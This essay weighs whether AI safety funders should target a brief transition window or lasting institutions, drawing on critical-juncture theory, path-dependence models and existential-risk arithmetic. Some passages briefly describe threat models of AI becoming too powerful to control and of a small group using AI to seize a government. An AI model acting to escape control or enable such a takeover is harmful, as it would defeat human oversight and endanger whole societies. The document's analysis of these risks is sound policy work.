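# Should AI safety strategy target brief transition windows or stable end-states?

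## The choice between short windows and lasting arrangements

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The people who do this work, and the governments and foundations that fund it, have to decide which period to focus on. Some focus on the few years in which AI overtakes people at most kinds of work, because they expect those years to determine much of what comes later. Others would rather design the laws, treaties and institutions meant to last after that transition. Most would like to do both, but they have limited money and time.

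The OpenAI Foundation, the charity attached to the maker of ChatGPT, will invest at least $1 billion over one year in medical research, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Fortune (2026) reported that the pledge follows an earlier commitment of $25 billion. OpenAI describes the resilience work as better defences against disease outbreaks, independent testing of AI models, industry standards and basic safety research. Most of that work would help during the transition, though good standards might last longer.

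A foundation focused on the transition itself could hold back most of its money, then spend it very fast. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser to the large funder Open Philanthropy, described this plan in an October 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. She thinks there may be only about twelve months between the point where AI can do nearly all AI research and the point where it is too powerful for anyone to control. In those months, a funder could buy AI labour in bulk to find security holes before attackers do, design countermeasures to new pathogens, help people negotiate, and work on keeping the next generation of AI honest. Most of the grant money would go to AI systems, whereas more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's went to human salaries when Cotra spoke. A few things, such as stocks of vaccines and protective equipment, would have to be bought earlier because they have long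 lead times. The fund might also be unable to buy enough AI labour, because the company with the best model may keep it for internal use or the price of computing power may jump just when the fund needs it. Cotra suggests owning chips or shares in chipmakers as a partial hedge.

The same billion could instead pay lawyers, diplomats and researchers to work now on rules meant to last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests rules on who may claim resources in space, what rights digital minds should have, and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize a government. Treaties take years to negotiate, and very capable AI might not shorten that much. Treaties can also stay in force for a long time. The most recent significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly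 sixty years.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's example is a pact between the United States and China under which whichever country reaches superintelligence first (AI far beyond the best humans in every field) respects the other's sovereignty and shares the gains. Suppose one country has a one-in-five chance of winning everything, which on average gives it the same share as a guaranteed fifth. It will prefer the guarantee if u(0.2) > 0.2 × u(1), where u is how much the country values a given share and u(0) is zero. The inequality holds whenever extra wealth matters less the more one already has, which seems likely if the total is enormous. It can fail for a government that cares mainly about being on top. The winner also loses its reason to honour the pact once it has won, so the pact needs enforcement that the winner cannot switch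 off. Forethought concedes that making such promises credible is very hard.

The pact also doesn't fit neatly into either way of spending the money, because it is a lasting arrangement with a closing date. A funder therefore has to ask whether a project concerns the transition or what follows, and also what will still be possible, and what will be cheaper, later on. Paying people to search for new drugs by hand looks like a poor use of money if AI will soon do it far better. A sceptic could extend this argument to everything except making AI trustworthy, since trustworthy AI could then handle the rest. Forethought answers that some problems arrive before the AI that could fix them. For example, if a small group used AI to take over a country, it would also control the later systems that might have undone the takeover.

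### The terms of the argument

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, be honest with them and accept correction. Similarly, however skilled a builder is, he is aligned with his client only if he builds the wall the client wanted and admits it if the wall is crooked, rather than hiding the crooked part behind plaster.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, but people use the term more loosely in conversation. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel where about seven of ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over ten years. When she pressed them on the conflict between these predictions, some retreated to a much milder idea of AGI. Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive may therefore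 be preparing for quite different events.

The transition period is the years in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most cognitive work better than they do. A family firm goes through something similar when an apprentice starts by fetching tools, then does most of the jobs, and eventually makes the decisions. The family may find it hard to name the year in which the apprentice began making them.

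A process is path dependent if its later course depends on which early events happened to occur. The first few people to cross a snowy field leave a track, everyone else follows it, and by evening there is one path where there could have been several. An outcome is contingent if somebody could plausibly have chosen differently and changed it. A traveller who misses a train because they stopped for coffee could have caught it by not stopping, but if a strike had cancelled the train, the stop would have made no difference.

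Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out. They argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make extreme forms of it technically feasible. Other features of society can still change after lock-in. Similarly, a house could face any direction before its foundations are laid. Afterwards its direction is fixed, but the owners can still repaint it and move the furniture.

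An end-state is a social arrangement meant to last indefinitely. A waystation is a stable intermediate condition from which people can still choose a good final outcome. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares it to educating a teenager who has no idea what to do in life, and to lost walkers climbing to higher ground before picking a direction. A funder can back a waystation without knowing what the best society looks like.

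By late 2026, OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September GovAI paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and others, reports that AI did 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Many researchers think the transition has begun because AI that helps build its successors could shorten every later step. In an "intelligence explosion", that loop would compress years of progress into months.

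### Three separate questions

People who warn of a closing window usually assume that short periods decide long-term outcomes, that people can recognise such a period while it lasts, and that they can steer it in a direction they choose. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, quotes a warning from the paper by Chan, Hinton and colleagues that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins. This warning is useful only if people can see signs of the explosion beforehand and respond effectively.

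In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) retell a case from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population, which made labour scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, while lords in the West did not. Serfdom hardened in the East, but in the West feudalism weakened and a modern economy became possible. Nagar and Eaves call the plague a critical juncture, roughly a short period in which choices matter much more than usual, and they expect AI to be another. Even if this account is right, it does not require anyone at the time to have seen what was at stake, and it would be odd to credit the Western lords with aiming at modern capitalism.

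Even the plague is less clear evidence than it looks that short periods decide long outcomes. Nagar and Eaves write that the shock magnified a small existing difference in institutions. If that difference had already made the later split nearly certain, the plague years did more to reveal the outcome than to decide it. Historians can test this by comparing places that were in similar condition when the same shock hit but made different choices. Statistical studies can measure whether the effects of an old event last for centuries, and formal models show under what conditions an early push lasts or fades.

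The broadest objection to aiming for lasting arrangements is that everything fades eventually. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) answers this "wash out" argument by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but then settles in one slot. A long history of upheaval therefore does not prove that upheaval will continue. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that history could settle. Whether AI would make it settle depends on particular mechanisms, such as AI-enforced institutions, and past centuries offer no direct test of those.

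The best evidence on whether people can recognise a short window in time is what they said before they knew the result, including the windows they announced that came to nothing. A list of famous turning points cannot show how often contemporaries raised false alarms. For AI there are also direct measurements, though they are hard to make. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at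 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most other people therefore cannot check why the best-placed outsiders think an acceleration is under way.

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review in early November, nearly four months later. If the window is about twelve months long, that delay uses up close to a third of it.

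Forethought proposes agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI has automated half of the labour of machine learning researchers. That would help counter the tendency to dismiss each small step, though people would still have to agree on how to measure that share. Anthropic's 26% covers one company and work done under high-level supervision, which may not be what Forethought has in mind. Experts also disagree about what would happen after any such trigger was reached. Naam (2026) sets out a sceptic's view of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and Chan, Hinton and colleagues, in their warning, call an explosion far from certain. They list shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it. At a July 2025 workshop held by the Georgetown research centre CSET, experts differed on how likely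 the extreme scenarios were, but the workshop's report concluded that these scenarios warrant preparation now.

To judge whether anyone can steer long-term outcomes, one has to compare what people set out to achieve with what they got, and check whether the laws and bodies they created kept working as intended. Forethought offers a hopeful case: the American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have persisted in recognisable form for about 250 years. But this is a single case, and it is famous because it lasted. A fair test would include constitutions that were meant to be just as durable but collapsed within a decade. For AI, the record is only a few years old and consists mostly of policies and company promises. Cotra's guess about how the companies' safety plans will fail is that, under pressure from competitors, the companies may never redirect much of their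 AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able workers might put only 100 of them on the problem.

A fund that waits for the decisive year succeeds only if the transition is decisive, the fund recognises it in time, and the fund can then steer it. Suppose its trustees put the chance of the first at 60%, and the chance of each later step, given the earlier ones, also at 60%. The plan then has about a 22% chance of working (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). That could still be an excellent bet if enough is at stake, but the chance of success is much lower than the 60% chance that the transition is decisive.

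Other combinations of answers call for different budgets. If short periods determine a great deal but nobody can recognise them in time, the money should go to things that work whenever such a period comes, such as vaccine stocks, standing testing bodies and laws with built-in triggers. If people can see the period coming but cannot steer it, protecting against bad outcomes matters more than planning for a good one. If short periods seldom determine much, the trustees have little reason to keep a reserve, and patient work on institutions can start this year.

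## What makes a short period a critical juncture

A foundation's trustees need to know what counts as a critical juncture before they can judge whether short periods decide long-term outcomes. Political scientists have worked on a definition since the 1960s. The earliest researchers traced known outcomes back to their origins. Later researchers asked what people at the time could have done instead, which is closer to the question a planner faces.

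### From known outcomes to open options

Lipset and Rokkan (1967), in *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, traced the differences between Western European countries' political parties to "three crucial junctures" in each nation's history. States and churches struggled for control of religious organisations during the Reformation, and for control of the new systems of mass education after the French Revolution. Early in the Industrial Revolution, landowners clashed with the rising business leaders of the towns. Lipset and Rokkan simplified each conflict to two possible results, which gives eight patterns of alliance and opposition across the three.

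The party systems of the 1960s still reflected the divisions of the 1920s, with few exceptions, and many of the parties were older than most voters. But Lipset and Rokkan worked backwards from existing parties. Their model links those parties to old conflicts and is much less useful for judging whether a particular king or minister could plausibly have chosen otherwise.

Collier and Collier's *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (1991) turned the idea into a framework for comparing countries. They define a critical juncture as a period of significant change that usually takes a different form in each country and is hypothesised to leave a different legacy in each. They studied eight Latin American countries in the years when each state first made a sustained attempt to shape an organised labour movement. In some countries, authoritarian governments kept the unions under tight control,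 while in others politicians mobilised workers as supporters. Collier and Collier trace later relations between unions, parties and governments to this difference.

Collier and Collier's framework also requires researchers to test rival explanations, including causes that are still present. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, give the example of Latin American miners and oil workers, who tended to work in isolated enclaves and often went on strike. If strikes stayed common for decades, the reason might be that the mines were still there, rather than something a government had once done to the unions. Collier and Collier also hold that every legacy must eventually end. Anyone who hopes to make a good AI settlement permanent, or fears a permanent bad one, is assuming that this rule has exceptions.

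Collier and Collier thought that leaders had real discretion at some junctures and very little at others. Political scientists then drew more heavily on economists' models of path dependence. If several paths were possible at the start, a researcher also has to study the ones nobody took. Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* describes this as a move from viewing a juncture after the event (ex post) to viewing it from before (ex ante). For example, James Mahoney's 2002 study of Central America treats a juncture as a point where people choose one of two or more alternatives. Researchers still disagree about how far earlier conditions determine that choice.

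### What the 2007 definition requires

Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) gave the ex ante view its most precise form in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, defining a critical juncture as a fairly brief period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest".

"Brief" means short compared with what follows. A decade could be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later. Absolute length also matters, because old constraints are more likely to return, or new ones to form, the longer a period lasts. Collier and Collier's junctures lasted between nine and twenty-three years, and Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that people stay unusually free for very long. The twelve months that Ajeya Cotra expects before AI becomes too powerful to control would easily be short enough if the effects lasted for decades. An AI transition spread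 over twenty years would fit the definition less well, even if it changed just as much.

"Heightened" means higher than before and after. An important decision doesn't qualify if somebody would probably have made it a few years later anyway. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national laws. Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that these rulings marked a critical juncture, although they became cornerstones of the European Union's legal order. The court always had an interest in extending its power, and a steady flow of cases gave it plenty of chances to do so. National judges and governments also took until 1979 to accept the doctrines fully, so the juncture would have lasted sixteen years.

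Capoccia and Kelemen see a much better candidate in Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, the 1958 treaty that founded the European Economic Community. This article lets national courts ask the European court how to interpret European law. The negotiators could easily have left it out. Once it was included, national judges used it to gain an ally in domestic disputes, litigants used it to fight domestic policies, and the European court gained a steady supply of cases in which it could make bolder judgments. Use of the procedure reinforced itself because each group had its own reasons to continue it.

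To find out whether people had a choice, a historian has to establish who the main decision-makers were, which options they had, and how close they came to choosing differently. Capoccia and Kelemen's model for this is Henry Turner's account of the weeks before Hitler became German chancellor in January 1933. Turner concluded that earlier events had ruled out a return to full democracy, but that a military regime was still possible. The army could have kept order, much of it was hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. About a dozen people made the decisions that mattered, and Turner found from the documents that they were free to choose between a military dictatorship and a Nazi one.

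This focus on a few powerful people deliberately departs from economics. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and many small chance events lead drivers to settle on one side of the road. In Europe, rulers often chose the side. The French authorities introduced a keep-right rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the practice across much of the continent. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore look first at leaders, officials and judges. Their own best case partly undermines this advice, because a low-level German customs official suggested Article 177. Governments had to agree to it, but a historian who studied only the leading statesmen might have missed its origin.

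### Sudden change and narrow escapes

Fast change can happen without a critical juncture. Snow may build up on a roof all winter until the roof collapses in a second. The collapse is a tipping point, where a slowly growing cause crosses a threshold. Somebody could have prevented it by clearing the roof that morning, the day before, or the week before. According to Capoccia and Kelemen, when a cause accumulates like this, the probability of the outcome rises steadily and no short period gives people unusual influence.

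Some of the most dramatic moments in AI may be tipping points rather than critical junctures. Suppose steady investment in chips and algorithms makes AI a little better at research each month, until one month it overtakes human researchers. Progress might then speed up sharply, but decisions made that month would not necessarily matter more than decisions made two years earlier. To call that month a critical juncture, one would have to show that it gave people options they lacked before and would soon lose, such as a chance for governments to agree on limits.

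A critical juncture can also pass without any change. Capoccia and Kelemen call a juncture a "near miss" when people could have made a large change and seriously considered it, but the old arrangement survived. Several European democracies came close to collapse between the world wars and recovered, partly because their leaders made good decisions. A researcher who studied only the democracies that fell could not tell which decisions made the difference. Capoccia also cites work by Curt Nichols and Adam Myers on American presidents who had the chance to remake the political order and failed to take it.

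In *What is a Critical Juncture?*, Soifer (2009) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on people, from productive conditions, which then send countries down different paths. A crisis may loosen the constraints on a government when no one has a workable plan or enough allies to use the opening. In such a near miss, preparing plans in advance might have changed the result.

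Collier and Munck require a critical juncture to be a major episode of institutional innovation with an enduring legacy. Their rule, "no legacy, no critical juncture", excludes near misses. It keeps researchers from using the label for every eventful year, but nobody can apply the label with confidence until long afterwards, and the rule leaves out cases where people acted well and kept something valuable. The 2007 definition is more useful to a planner, because an AI disaster that somebody narrowly prevented would leave no new institution behind and so wouldn't count under Collier and Munck's rule. However, people may not be able to apply the 2007 definition while a juncture is still under way.

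### A score for criticalness

Historians often disagree about which of two periods mattered more. To clarify such disputes, Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score with two parts. The "probability jump" is the rise in the probability of the outcome, with more weight if the outcome ends up close to certain. "Temporal leverage" compares how long the juncture's effects run with how long the juncture itself lasted. Their formula is:

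CJ = [(P1 − P0) / (1 − ln P1)] × ln(T1 / T0)

P0 is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P1 is its probability afterwards. T0 is the length of the juncture, T1 is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. If P1 is close to 1, the divisor is close to 1 and the jump counts almost in full. A lower P1 makes the divisor larger, so a jump of the same size counts for less.

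The logarithm of the time ratio keeps very old events from scoring highest just because they are old. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 only doubles this part of the score. A period that lasted as long as the time that followed it scores zero, and a period that scores zero or less was not a critical juncture.

Capoccia and Kelemen compare a decision made years before an outcome, which raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, with one made only hours before, which raised it from 0.9 to 0.95. They give no exact durations. Suppose the early juncture lasted one year and ended ten years before the outcome:

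(0.5 / 1.511) × ln(10) = 0.331 × 2.303 ≈ 0.76

Now suppose the late one lasted one hour and ended five hours before the outcome:

(0.05 / 1.051) × ln(5) = 0.048 × 1.609 ≈ 0.08

The early juncture scores about ten times as high, mostly because its probability part is seven times as large, while its time part is only 1.4 times as large.

Because P0 is measured at the lowest point, near misses can score above zero. For example, a democracy's chance of survival might fall from 0.9 to 0.4 during a crisis and then recover to 0.9. Comparing the years before and after the crisis would show no change, but the jump from the lowest point is 0.5.

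Capoccia and Kelemen warn that the score is only a heuristic, and they don't suggest that historians calculate it. Nobody can assign precise probabilities to events that happened once. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, a later paper on method, argues that researchers who call an event a critical juncture often leave their causal claim unclear. It proposes treating an 80% probability as a claim that the event occurs in 80% of possible worlds. This makes the claim easier to understand, but historians still have no way to determine the percentage.

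The result also depends on where an analyst draws the boundaries. If the late decision took one minute rather than an hour, its score rises from 0.08 to about 0.27, even though its effect on the outcome does not change.

### Why the score is a poor guide to spending

A planner would have to know the outcome and its timing before calculating temporal leverage. The timing is ambiguous even for past events, because Capoccia and Kelemen describe temporal leverage in two ways. In their formula, T1 runs from the end of the juncture to the outcome. When they discuss Germany, however, they compare the one month of January 1933 with the twelve years that the Nazi regime lasted, a ratio of 144 with a logarithm of about 5.0. If the outcome is instead a fully consolidated dictatorship, which Hitler arguably had by August 1934, the gap is about eighteen months and the logarithm about 2.9. People who want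 a lasting AI settlement care most about how long it survives, but nobody in January 1933 could have known that the Nazi regime would last twelve years.

The score also leaves out what is at stake. Suppose a safety measure raises the probability of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 0.9 to 0.95. This is the same jump as in the low-scoring example above, but it halves the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, which most funders would consider an enormous achievement. A historian explaining why things turned out well could still reasonably treat the measure as minor, since they would probably have turned out well without it.

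For a planner, the score's most serious gap is that it measures how much a period decided but not whether anyone could have influenced the outcome. Suppose a deadlocked assembly chooses between two constitutions by drawing lots. The winning constitution's probability jumps from 0.5 to nearly 1, and it may last for a century, so the score is high. But no amount of money or argument would have helped either side win the draw.

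Article 177 has the same problem in a milder form. The governments that signed the treaty chose to include the article, but they did not foresee that it would help create something close to a federal legal system. If they had, some of them might have fought to keep it out. The score does not measure how far a particular person or organisation could move the probability in the direction they want, given what they know at the time, so a funder needs to estimate that separately.

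### Which part of AI is at a juncture

The definition's "outcome of interest" must belong to a specific unit of analysis, as Capoccia and Kelemen call it, such as a single organisation, a public policy, a party system or a whole political regime. A period can be a critical juncture for a country's party system but not for its form of government. Many institutions survive revolutions and wars almost unchanged, and one institution can face a critical juncture in a year when little else changes.

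Nagar and Eaves, who expect AI to be another critical juncture, follow Acemoglu and Robinson in using the term for the shock that disrupts existing institutions. Collier and Munck think it is important to distinguish the shock from the juncture. They cite the political scientist Sidney Tarrow's account of 11 September 2001, in which the attacks were the shock and the juncture was the major change in the American legal system that followed. A shock may also have no such effect. Collier and Collier concluded that even the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the political changes they studied in Latin America.

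In this sense, AI is a shock or a series of shocks, and someone still has to show which institutions it has opened to change. The deepfake case that Nagar and Eaves describe suggests that the answer will vary. When deepfakes first appeared, American social media platforms removed those reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. Specific laws covered the copyright complaints but not the privacy ones. China passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, although officials often applied them poorly. The technology was new in both countries, but the American platforms kept following old copyright law.

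A global AI treaty appears to be far from a critical juncture. Chatham House (2026) describes a deadlock in which countries seeking growth refuse regulation that might slow them down, and rival powers can't trust each other to respect limits on military AI. It sees room for limited coordination in narrow domains, but rapid progress on global rules may become possible only "when the costs of inaction become too great". If so, the constraints on a treaty are still tight and might loosen only after a disaster.

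A single AI company could reach a critical juncture in its governance even if national law and international relations stayed the same. Suppose its board has three months to rewrite the company's charter and decide who can overrule the chief executive on safety. This period would be a strong candidate because the directors have several real options, and the new charter may be very hard to amend once investors have bought shares under it.

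Some people who worry about AI would reply that the separate junctures could merge. If one company's systems became powerful enough to let a small group take over a government, the decision about who controls that company would also settle the future of laws and treaties. This is possible, but the claim that one institution could come to dominate the others needs its own evidence. Without that evidence, a funder who hears that "the window for AI" is closing still doesn't know what to pay for. A foundation that spends its whole reserve while companies are writing their charters may have nothing left if the constraints on a treaty loosen five years later.

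## When an early push lasts and when it fades

A choice made during a critical juncture matters in the long run only if something keeps it in place afterwards. The models of path dependence that political scientists borrowed from economists are simple enough to show exactly when an early push lasts. Other equally simple models show early pushes fading.

### How a small lead takes over a market

An option has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) models two such technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. People buy one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each purchase makes the chosen technology slightly better for later buyers.

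Suppose each buyer's natural preference is worth 10 units and each past purchase of a product adds 1 to its value. People who prefer A will still buy it when B is five purchases ahead. Once B is more than ten ahead, they buy B too, because its lead outweighs their preference. From then on everybody buys B, and its lead keeps growing.

Until that happens, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses, and eventually it crosses one of the two thresholds. Knowing every buyer's preferences wouldn't be enough to predict which technology would win, because that depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive. But the odds can be calculated. If the people who prefer B felt three times as strongly, A would need a lead of more than 30 to win them over, while B would still need a lead of only a little over ten. A would then take the market only about a quarter of the time.

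A small subsidy can determine whether A or B wins while the market is still open, but it does almost nothing later. When A is 500 purchases ahead, even people who prefer B get 490 units more from A, so a subsidy of 20 for B changes nobody's choice. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to work may overshoot and drive A out altogether. The drop in what the same money can achieve is probably the clearest argument for acting in a window.

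The argument depends on returns that keep increasing. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use up the good dam sites. When returns diminish, buyers turn to whichever technology is behind, and the market goes back to an even split whatever happened at the start. Arthur also points out that both technologies can survive if the gains from wider use eventually run out.

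### The keyboard and its critics

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) gives the most famous example of increasing returns. Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters on his early typewriter so that its metal arms would jam less often. Remington took over production in 1873, but the machine sold slowly. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rivals were introducing machines with more sensible keyboards and without the metal arms. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

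David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. A typist's training was useful only on a machine with the same layout. As offices bought more QWERTY machines, more typists learned QWERTY, which gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY. Expectations may also have helped, since people had reason to choose the layout they thought everyone else would choose.

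David also thought the industry had standardised on the wrong layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the rival Dvorak keyboard, in which faster typing paid for a typist's retraining within ten days of full-time work. Economists have argued about this claim ever since. If it were true, an employer with thousands of typists could apparently profit easily by retraining them. David answered that few employers will pay for a skill their typists can take to another firm.

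In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that economists have lumped together three kinds of lasting choice. Some do no harm, like parting one's hair on the left for life because of a whim. Others turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Only the third kind is an avoidable market mistake, where people knew, or could have found out, that a better option was worth its cost and still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is very difficult to show that a choice was this kind of mistake, even though lasting choices are easy to find.

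Liebowitz and Margolis expect such mistakes to be rare because somebody can usually profit from preventing them. They borrow an example from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989), in which option A pays the first users more but option B pays more once enough people have joined. In their version, the options are two towns competing for firms, and each town has a single landowner. If 100 firms will eventually come, A's landowner can afford to spend up to 1,450 units on attracting them, and B's landowner up to 2,090. B's landowner can therefore outbid A's for the early firms, although A looks better to them at first.

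Their main historical case is the contest between Betamax and VHS home video recorders. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines took a larger cassette that held more tape. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling one that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. The market had increasing returns, since people wanted to swap and rent tapes, but Sony still lost its early lead to a product that buyers preferred. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments that support the same conclusion. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

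David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replies that Liebowitz and Margolis have defined the problem so narrowly that it would hardly ever be observed. If everyone knew they would gain from a switch even after paying all the costs of organising it, they would probably have switched before anyone could study them. People are often stuck because organising a switch costs so much, and a better choice at the start might have avoided that cost. David also argues that a process can be path dependent without being inefficient. It may settle on one of several equally good outcomes, as when a country drives on the left or the right.

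In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) adds that looking only at the present hides much of the cost of an old mistake. His example is the millennium bug, a flaw in how old software stored dates, which he expected to cost the world about $300 billion to fix. At each stage, patching the old programs was cheaper than starting again, so each patch looked like a sensible investment, even if the whole series cost far more than better date formats would have at the outset. He also thinks economic theory gives no reason to presume that a market with strong network effects has settled on the best option, so he believes it is up to the sceptics to prove that it has.

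Even if David is right about who bears the burden of proof, nobody yet knows how common harmful lock-in is. David himself said in 1985 that one could not tell from the keyboard story how much of the world works this way. The evidence against him comes mostly from markets, where an owner can profit from moving everyone to something better. Nobody owns a constitution or a treaty in that sense, and Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) accept that much less is known about lock-in outside markets. Their objection is therefore stronger against fears about, for example, a bad technical standard for AI systems than against fears about a bad system of government.

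To show path dependence, David wants historians to find a point where several stable paths were open and show that nobody chose between them mainly for their long-run consequences. Remington's mechanics, for example, were trying to sell typewriters. Such cases are good evidence that small early causes can have lasting effects, but they are no evidence that people can deliberately use a window to produce the lasting effects they want.

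### An urn that remembers

David compares the spread of keyboards to a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of coloured balls, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each draw makes the drawn colour more likely next time.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Start with one red ball and one blue. By symmetry, the expected final share of red is 1/2, though the actual share could end up anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. Now add one red ball before the first draw. The urn holds two red and one blue, and the expected final share of red rises to 2/3. It stays at 2/3 because the draws balance out on average. The next ball is red with probability 2/3, which takes the share to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which takes it to 1/2:

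(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

If the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, adding one red ball raises red's expected final share only to about 50.5%. The chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 50% to 75% in the small urn, but only to about 54% in the large one. Raising red's expected share in the large urn to 2/3 would take fifty extra red balls.

Acting early therefore has more effect in the urn model, but there is no short period of special influence. If an urn holds n balls, half of each colour, adding one red ball raises the expected share of red by 1/(2(n + 1)), an amount that shrinks smoothly as the urn fills. A critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense would require something that makes influence unusually high for a while, compared with both before and after.

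The simple urn also doesn't lock in to a single colour, since the final share can settle at, say, 30% or 80% red. David's keyboard story needs stronger feedback, in which a leading colour attracts more than its proportional share of new balls until it takes over almost completely. Both versions assume that nobody ever removes a ball, so early choices are permanent. That is a strong assumption to make about laws, companies or governments.

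### A process that forgets

Institutions fail, and people sometimes repair them. A second illustration allows for both. A country has either a good regime or a bad one. Each year a good regime fails with probability 0.02, and people replace a bad one with a good one with probability 0.01. In the long run the country has a good regime a third of the time:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 1/3

This is true whichever regime it starts with. Imagine two such countries, one starting with a good regime and the other with a bad one. In the first year, the chance of a good regime is 100% in one and 0% in the other. That gap shrinks by 3% a year, so half of it is gone after about 23 years and about 5% is left after 100 years (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). By then the chance of a good regime is about 37% in the first country and 32% in the second.

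If reformers halve the failure rate to 0.01, the long-run share of good years rises from a third to a half and stays there as long as the lower rate lasts. In a world like this, changing the rates eventually matters more than timing a push well.

However, a lasting change can take centuries to catch up with an early push. Replacing a bad regime with a good one today adds about 33 good years in total before the advantage disappears. If reformers instead leave the bad regime alone and halve the failure rate of any good regime that follows, it takes about 280 years to gain as many good years. A funder who cares mainly about the next few decades could reasonably prefer the immediate push, even though its effect fades.

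The comparison also assumes that the lower failure rate is permanent. An independent court might make a good regime less likely to fail, but a later government can abolish the court. If it does, the reform's effect fades like that of any other early push. People who favour lasting institutions therefore need to explain what will keep the rates from changing back. Statistical studies of historical persistence can partly test whether real societies behave more like the urn or these two countries.

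### What a dangerous century is worth

Survival raises the same question about what comes afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how valuable it is to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, which assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, that the risk is the same in every century, and that a catastrophe ends everything.

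At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average (0.8 / 0.2 = 4). Eliminating all of this century's risk, but none of the risk after it, would add one century to that average, because humanity would be certain to survive this century and could then expect the usual four. At a constant 0.1% risk, it would also add one century, raising the average from 999 to 1,000.

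In this model, protection is worth the same however great the danger is, though many people expect it to be worth more when the danger is greater. A higher risk makes it more likely that this century's effort is what saves everyone, but it also makes it more likely that something else kills everyone soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The answer is very different if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after. Humanity stands to lose this century and an expected 999 more, so removing the 20% risk is worth about 200 centuries (0.2 × 1,000). The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how the gain depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk then falls.

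| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (it never falls) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 83 | 28 | 4 |
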